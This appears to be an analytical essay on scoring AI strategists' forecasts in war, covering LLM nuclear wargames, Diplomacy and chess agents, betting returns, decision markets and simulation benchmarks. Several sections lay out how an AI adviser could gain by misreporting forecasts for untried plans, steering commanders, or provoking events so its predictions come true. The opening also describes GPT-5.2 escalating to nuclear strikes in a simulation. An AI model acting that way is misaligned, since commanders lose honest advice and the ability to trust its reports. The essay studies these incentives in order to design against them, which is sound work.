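The models made some of their worst forecasts when GPT-5.2 changed its behavior under a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done what it signaled for five turns and had repeatedly chosen major conventional operations. Claude forecast another such operation for the fifteenth and last turn. GPT-5.2, which was behind, launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

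That forecast was wrong by 370 points on the turn that decided the winner, but it added only about 25 points to Claude's average error over the 15-turn game. Even with a correct forecast, Claude might still have lost, because it would also have needed a good reply.

In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It identified the risk that desperation would make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons, but gave this too little weight and predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won by a knockout.

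*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a similar mistake by Gemini. Near the end of a 20-turn game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fear Gemini's nuclear superiority and rely on conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. In a different game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It then predicted another threat, but GPT-5.2 attacked.

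The simulation sometimes replaced a model's nuclear action with a more extreme one, to represent mistakes and technical failures. GPT-5.2 chose actions numbered 725 and 950 in its two attacks on Gemini, and this rule turned both into all-out nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a criticism of the study and its press coverage, objects to headlines that presented the results as the model's own recommendations. The rule also matters for judging skill, because GPT-5.2 won both games with final moves that chance had made stronger.

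Gemini's forecasts would have been wrong even without the accidents. They were based on GPT-5.2's long run of restrained behaviour, which was good evidence until GPT-5.2 had nothing to lose by abandoning restraint.

### Predicting moves and winning games

Chess separates prediction from performance more clearly, because researchers have millions of recorded human games and can measure how strongly a program plays. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a program called Maia to predict the moves of amateur players at different levels, and it got about half of them right. Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, chose the same move as the human player roughly four times in ten or fewer. But Maia plays like an amateur and has almost no chance of beating Stockfish.

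The comparison is a little unfair because Stockfish's developers designed it to find strong moves, not to predict weak ones. The comparison still shows that a system can plan extremely well without imitating or forecasting its opponent. This works in chess because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a way of playing that guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does.

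That guarantee seldom holds in war, because both sides can lose and other countries may join in. The board game Diplomacy is closer to war. Seven players, each leading a European power, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a player usually needs support from others to win. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an AI system without human games on a version in which players can't talk. The system beat strong humans in a two-player variant, but in the full game its style of play did not fit with that of systems trained on human games. A strategist that can't anticipate how others behave may therefore do badly when it depends on them.

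Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured both prediction and strength in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They started with a model that imitated human players, then added a search for better moves with a penalty for straying too far from what a human would do. In its simplest form, the method gives each move $a$ a probability proportional to

$$
\tau(a)\,e^{V(a)/\lambda},
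$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human would choose the move, $V(a)$ is its estimated value and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose humans attack in the east 60% of the time and in the west 40%, but the western attack has a 60% chance of success and the eastern one 50%. With a heavy penalty ($\lambda=1$), the system attacks in the west 42% of the time, almost as humans do. With a light one ($\lambda=0.1$), it does so 64% of the time.

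In Diplomacy, the resulting system predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and played much better. An army that compared only the two systems' predictions would have thought them equally good. In chess and Go, adding search improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves, perhaps because human players also look ahead. These results suggest that predicting people and planning well can support each other.

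A later Diplomacy paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports a 200-game tournament with two AI systems and 62 human players. Both systems used a model of human play to keep their strategies close to how people behave, and they came first and third in the ratings. The result is good evidence for combining prediction with planning, though a board game has fixed rules and far fewer possible surprises than a war.

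### Players who predicted their own success

Political scientists have long suspected that leaders start wars because they overestimate themselves. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Overconfidence in Wargames* by having 200 people play the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute, who could negotiate or fight. Before playing, each person predicted their rank among the 200.

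The players' average true rank had to be about 100, but their average prediction was better than that, so as a group they were overconfident. Players who expected to do better were more likely to attack, and those with the highest expectations tended to perform worst.

The players' overconfidence gives commanders a reason to distrust a strategist's confidence in its own plans. It is weaker evidence about forecasting skill, because each player made only one prediction of this kind. The prediction may also have helped to cause the result. A player who expected to win might attack and provoke a damaging war, whereas a forecast about somebody else's election doesn't change the votes. The experiment involved people, and AI systems may not share their overconfidence.

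### Accuracy and betting returns

Betting is a simpler way to compare forecasting with acting on forecasts. In Prophet Arena, a benchmark that began in 2025, AI models forecast events in live prediction markets. The benchmark measures the accuracy of their probabilities with the Brier score and calculates what they would have earned by betting according to those probabilities. The model with the best Brier score has not always been the one that would have earned the most.

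The mathematics explains why they can differ. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays one dollar if an event happens, and the true chance is 60%. Three forecasters bet one dollar on whichever side looks cheap to them:

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Average return with a fixed bet | Typical growth per bet with the Kelly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.0064 | +20% | +0.7% |
| 49% | 0.0121 | −20% | −0.4% |
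| 90% | 0.09 | +20% | −25% |

When the size of the bet is fixed, a forecaster's profit depends only on which side of the market price the forecast falls. The forecaster at 49% is much more accurate than the one at 90% but bets against the event and loses money. The 90% forecast earns as much as the best one because both are on the right side of the price.

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, sets the size of each bet to make the bettor's money grow as fast as possible over the long run. If a bettor believes an event has probability $q$ and the market price is $m$, the rule multiplies their money by $q/m$ if the event happens and by $(1-q)/(1-m)$ if it does not. The logarithm of that multiple equals the gap between the market's logarithmic score and the bettor's, so a better logarithmic score always means more money, as long as there are no fees and bets don't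 move the price.

Accuracy and returns can therefore match perfectly or hardly at all, depending on how the forecaster turns probabilities into bets. Under the Kelly rule, the forecaster at 90% keeps losing money because it bets far too much each time.

Returns also take a long time to measure. If a system's bets earn 5% on average, an 80% chance of detecting that advantage would require about 2,500 independent bets priced at 50 cents. At 10 cents it would require about 23,000, because one winning bet pays for nine losing ones and a few lucky long shots can decide the ranking.

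### How many forecasters stand behind the evidence

These studies are compatible with a positive correlation between predicting well and performing well, but they are too small to establish one or estimate its size. RAID's 18 pairs of battles compared one program with one kind of staff, and Payne's 650 forecasts came from three language models. More battles or turns would measure those forecasters better, but finding out whether good forecasters in general make good planners would require comparing more forecasters.

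If the true correlation between forecasting skill and skill at the games were 0.5, researchers would need about 24 independently built systems to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.3, they would need about 68. They would need more if some systems came from the same company or learned from much the same data, because each of those would add less evidence than an independent system. They would also need more if the tests were short, because luck in either the forecasts or the games makes a real correlation look weaker.

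## Scoring forecasts about the strategist's own plans

An army could ask the strategist to forecast what would follow from each plan open to the commander, instead of comparing forecasting records with results in games. A planner needs these interventional forecasts to choose between plans. But the commander carries out only one plan, so the forecasts about the others can never be checked against an outcome.

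### Plans the army never tries

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders forecast what would happen under each available action, and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to pick one. The organisers then cancel all bets on the actions not taken. An army could likewise void every question about a rejected plan.

Voiding gives a strategist a reason to lie. Suppose an army can relieve a besieged port by land assault or by airlift. The strategist believes the assault has a 20% chance of success and the airlift 60%, and the commander always picks the plan with the higher forecast.

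| What the strategist reports | Plan chosen | Expected Brier score | Army's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault 20%, airlift 60% | Airlift | 0.24 | 60% |
| Assault 20%, airlift 5% | Assault | 0.16 | 20% |

The strategist gets a better score by falsely giving the airlift a 5% chance of success, because the assault then goes ahead instead and its result is easier to predict. Nobody will discover that the 5% was false, since nobody will fly the airlift. If the strategist did this many times, its record would still show perfect calibration, with its 20% plans succeeding 20% of the time. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that a forecaster faces no later penalty for a false forecast about an action that nobody takes.

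The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this flaw in 2010. Replacing the Brier score with another rule doesn't reliably fix it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule makes honesty the best policy in every case if the decision-maker always picks the option with the highest forecast.

Scoring the strategist by how much it improves on the staff's estimates creates another temptation, because the strategist could gain most by steering the commander towards whichever plan the staff had misjudged most. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. A market gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-in-three chance. If she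 says so, the company invests in wind, where she has no error to correct, and she earns nothing. If she gives her real estimate for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

Even an honest strategist can have a misleading record. If it overrates a plan, the commander will probably try the plan and discover the error. But if it underrates airlifts, for example, the commander never orders one and the error stays hidden. A strategist that is too pessimistic about unusual plans could therefore keep a good record for years.

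### Choosing plans by lottery

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can guarantee honest forecasts about every plan only if every plan has some chance of being carried out. If the commander would never order an airlift, two strategists that disagreed only about airlifts would expect the same score from any given report. The score therefore couldn't give both an incentive to tell the truth.

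Their remedy is to choose the plan by a weighted lottery and divide its score by the probability it had of being chosen. If the commander carries out plan $a$ with probability $\phi_a$, and $B_a$ is the expected Brier score for the forecast about that plan, the strategist's expected penalty is

$$
\sum_a \phi_a\times\frac{B_a}{\phi_a}=\sum_a B_a .
$$

A plan with a 5% chance of being carried out has its score multiplied by 20, which makes up for the 95% of cases in which nobody scores it. The strategist therefore expects the same penalty as if the army had tried every plan.

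At the port, suppose the plan with the higher forecast has a 95% chance of being chosen and the other has a 5% chance. An honest strategist expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. If it falsely forecasts 5% for the airlift, its expected penalty rises to about 0.70, so it does better by being honest. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have reason to work on all of them.

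The large multipliers make the scores very noisy. If the lottery picks the assault and it succeeds, the strategist's penalty is 12.8, while its penalty for an airlift is less than 0.4 whatever happens. The army would need about 23 times as many decisions to measure the strategist's average score as precisely as if it saw the results of both plans every time. Making the lottery less dangerous would add noise, because a plan with a 0.1% chance of being picked would have its score multiplied by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) makes the same objection to small probabilities.

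The commander would also have to obey the lottery. On average, the army's chance of success would fall only from 60% to 58%. But one time in 20, the commander would send soldiers into an assault that would probably fail, despite having a better plan, to give the adviser a reason to forecast honestly. No commander could justify that to the soldiers or the government. In a war for a country's survival, there might be no later decision that could benefit from what the army learned.

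Chen and colleagues concede that such a commitment is "possibly noncredible". If the strategist expects the commander to ignore the lottery whenever it picks the assault, the strategist has the same reason to lie as before.

Randomising is easier to accept when the stakes are small, the options are about equally good and the choice comes up often. An army could draw lots between two supply roads of similar risk, or between two patrol times. It may want to do this anyway, because an enemy can ambush a convoy that always takes the same road. With a 60–40 split between the roads, the multipliers would be only about 1.7 and 2.5. In a training exercise, an army could draw lots between whole plans. The resulting record would be good evidence of how well the AI forecasts convoys and exercises, but weaker evidence of how well it forecasts campaigns.

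*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the lottery by having two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest forecast from any of them. If one strategist falsely gave the airlift a 5% chance of success, a rival could still give it 60%. The commander would then order the airlift, and the first strategist would be scored on its 5% forecast. The paper proves that the decision-maker chooses the best option in equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

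This would suit Hill and Blair's proposal to run several AIs on the same problem, but it only removes a reason to lie. The army still wouldn't attempt an airlift if all the systems sincerely underrated airlifts.

### Rewarding the adviser for results

Another way to avoid the lottery is to ask for a recommendation and reward the adviser according to how well it turns out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse an adviser who recommends one action, forecasts its result and receives shares in the value the decision-maker obtains. The shares give the adviser a reason to recommend the best action.

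For a plan that either succeeds or fails, one such rule starts with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure and subtracts the Brier score. If the plan's true chance of success is $p$ and the strategist reports it honestly, its expected reward is

$$
p-p(1-p)=p^2 .
$$

The strategist expects 0.36 from recommending the airlift and 0.04 from recommending the assault, so it recommends the airlift. It also has a reason to report 60%, because its forecast affects only the Brier part of the reward.

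The drawback appears when a plan can have more than two results. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule which always encourages the best recommendation cannot also give the adviser a reason to reveal more about that plan than its expected value. Suppose the army values full relief of the port at 100, a month's food at 60 and failure at 0. One plan is certain to deliver a month's food. Another has a 60% chance of full relief and a 40% chance of failure. Both are worth 60 on average, so the strategist would gain nothing by telling the commander which of the two it had recommended. The commander would want to know, because only the second plan calls for preparing to evacuate the port.

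Adding a reward for accurate forecasts of the separate results would bring back the original problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an adviser rewarded only by the Brier score would prefer a plan certain to end badly over the best plan if the best plan's result were uncertain.

Before the campaign began, the army would also have to assign a number to every result it cared about, including civilian deaths and damage to alliances. Because the reward depends on whether campaigns succeed, a record of rewards would grow as slowly as a record of campaigns. Giving an adviser a share in the results is therefore better for motivating it than for quickly judging its skill.

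The company behind the strategist may have a stake in which plan is chosen. If it also makes transport aircraft, it might gain more from an airlift than from any forecasting score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier shows that an expert with a stake in a decision usually has a reason to misreport, and proposes payments that compensate the expert when the decision goes against its interests. To set these payments, an army would need to know how much the company stood to gain from each plan.

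### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can change whether the event it describes happens, as well as which plan the commander chooses. The usual theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. But military warnings are meant to influence the events they describe.

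Suppose a commander will reinforce a border town if the forecast chance of attack is at least 50%. The chance is 60% without reinforcements and 10% with them. If the strategist reports 60%, the commander reinforces the town and the chance falls to 10%. If it reports 10%, the commander does nothing and the chance stays at 60%. Any single number it reports will be wrong. If it reports 60% and no attack comes, it gets a penalty of 0.36, even though its warning probably prevented an attack.

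The strategist could avoid the contradiction by giving two forecasts, 10% with reinforcements and 60% without. But the commander will either send reinforcements or not, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. Alternatively, the army could score forecasts that it kept sealed until after the event so that they couldn't affect what happened, but then nobody could use them as warnings.

An adversary may also react to a forecast. If the enemy learns that the strategist expects an attack on the western pass, it can attack the eastern one, and a forecast that was accurate when made will get a bad score. In other cases the forecast increases the danger. Suppose a high forecast of war leads the army to mobilise, the enemy sees this and mobilises too, and the chance of war is 20% plus half of whatever the strategist reports. The only honest forecast is 40%, which makes the chance 20% + 20% = 40%.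 Its expected Brier score is 0.24. If the strategist reports 0%, the chance of war is 20% and its expected score is 0.20, the best it can get. The false report makes war less likely, but the commander hears that there is no danger when the chance of war is 20%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this is a general problem. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast has been made. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast where a different forecast has a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

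The possible error is smaller when forecasts have less influence. In a simple simulation using a score equivalent to the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the forecast's influence, they design scoring rules that make the error as small as desired. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two answers, such as which of three towns an enemy will attack first. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions.

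A system might not exploit its influence even when that would improve its score. Oesterheld and colleagues find that some training methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. One is to retrain the system repeatedly on what happened after its last forecasts, treating those outcomes as fixed. An army would therefore need to know how the developer trained its strategist, as well as the rule for scoring the forecasts.

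Sometimes more than one forecast would be honest. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate, because publishing any of them would produce exactly that chance of a run. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score doesn't favour the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. Two governments watching each other's mobilisation could be in much the same position.

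A strategist that influences operations could make its own forecasts come true. Suppose a ceasefire has a 50% chance of collapsing by May. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the strategist can recommend provocative patrols that raise the chance to 95%, and forecasts 95%, its expected score improves to about 0.05. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions research on this incentive, including what it calls "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which reward only actions that help the decision-maker. Subtracting the Brier score from a reward for success has this effect for the strategist's own plans, because the strategist earns more if a plan succeeds, whatever chance above zero it gave the plan.

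The army could instead use one system to forecast and another to plan. This would remove most of the opportunity for sabotage, but the good record would then belong to the system that didn't make the plans.

### Judging the rejected plan afterwards

After a war, historians and officers will argue about whether a rejected plan would have worked, but their opinions are a poor substitute for an outcome. In *Counterfactual History*, Tetlock (2015) describes asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would have survived if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say yes and liberals no, so consistently that the question could have served as a test of ideology. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have happened without him as president. Officers who had backed opposing plans would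 probably disagree in a similar way.

Tetlock suggests that forecasts too rare to score can at least be checked for consistency. The same check would work on untried plans. If a strategist gave an airlift a 5% chance of lifting the siege but a 10% chance of lifting it within a week, at least one of the forecasts would be wrong. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that inconsistent forecasts could still be fairly good. A consistent set can also be entirely mistaken, and a strategist that lied carefully about the airlift would pass the check.

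IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won, later ran a programme on such questions. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on which methods produce accurate judgements about what would have happened in different circumstances. The agency therefore had little evidence that organisations usually drew the right lessons from their failures. FOCUS was meant to develop and test better methods.

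Nobody can rerun history, so IARPA tested the methods in its FOCUS program by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. The agency says FOCUS helped analysts correctly answer how history would have differed if someone had acted differently on a given date. Its summary gives no accuracy figures or comparison between methods, so readers can't tell from it how large the improvement was. Success in a simulation also wouldn't show that the analysts were right about real history.

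### Copying a game and changing one thing

A simulation can run every plan, so it can reveal a strategist's false forecast about a plan that nobody would otherwise have tried. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. An AI system receives a report on a game at turn 60, with tables, a history of events and maps, and forecasts the state of the game between 30 and 210 turns later. One question is whether the Komi, a civilisation with 19 cities at turn 60, will have more than 25 at turn 240.

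The main test contains 4,655 yes-or-no questions, but they all come from 11 games, so many of the answers are related. If answers within a game had a correlation of 0.3, the questions would provide only about as much evidence as 36 independent ones. An army could add more games, unlike wars, for little more than the cost of computing.

GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score, 0.220, of the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely. The nine averaged 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead but 0.264 on those 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had little trouble reading the reports.

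The models also underestimated how likely bad outcomes were. In a related analysis, a model had to name an amount of gold that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. For the turns furthest ahead, the treasury fell below that amount about half the time. A commander would want to know about this fault before relying on a strategist's worst-case estimate of its own army's supplies.

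Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the simulation and scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions was 0.43. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation was 0.63 for the nearest questions, 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead and 0.48 for the most distant. The comparison leaves out ForecastBench's market questions.

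The 0.43 correlation between models' scores in the simulation and their real-world forecasting may mostly reflect general ability. The 30 models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, and a much newer model will usually do better on both tests. Simulation scores had about as high a rank correlation, 0.48, with an index of AI models' general capabilities. An army choosing between two equally capable models would therefore learn less from the simulation than the 0.43 suggests.

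To test interventional forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the altered game continue. Each model forecast the same events with and without being told about the change. They then measured how much closer the informed forecast came to what happened in the altered game. Being told about the change made all nine models' forecasts more accurate on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

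In a further test, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the wording added a condition that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The altered game may have been harder to predict, or the model may have misjudged the effects of becoming a republic, and the test doesn't show which.

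Neither change is a plan, but an army could use the same method to copy a simulated siege, try the assault in one copy and the airlift in another, and score the strategist's forecasts for both. Lee and colleagues also suggest running each game many times with different random events, which would show roughly how likely each outcome was. The army could then check directly whether the strategist had ranked the plans correctly.

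Lee and colleagues describe the interventions as demonstrations, too small to be a full test. They also warn that Freeciv is a simplified world and that the format of the reports can affect the forecasts. They have no firm human baseline, because only ten people took part in a trial and the participants' combined forecast did slightly worse than giving every possible answer equal probability.

The civilisations in ForecastBench-Sim follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues caution that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. An army could use human opponents, as DARPA's RAID experiments did, but people who played the same siege hundreds of times would remember what the other side did before.
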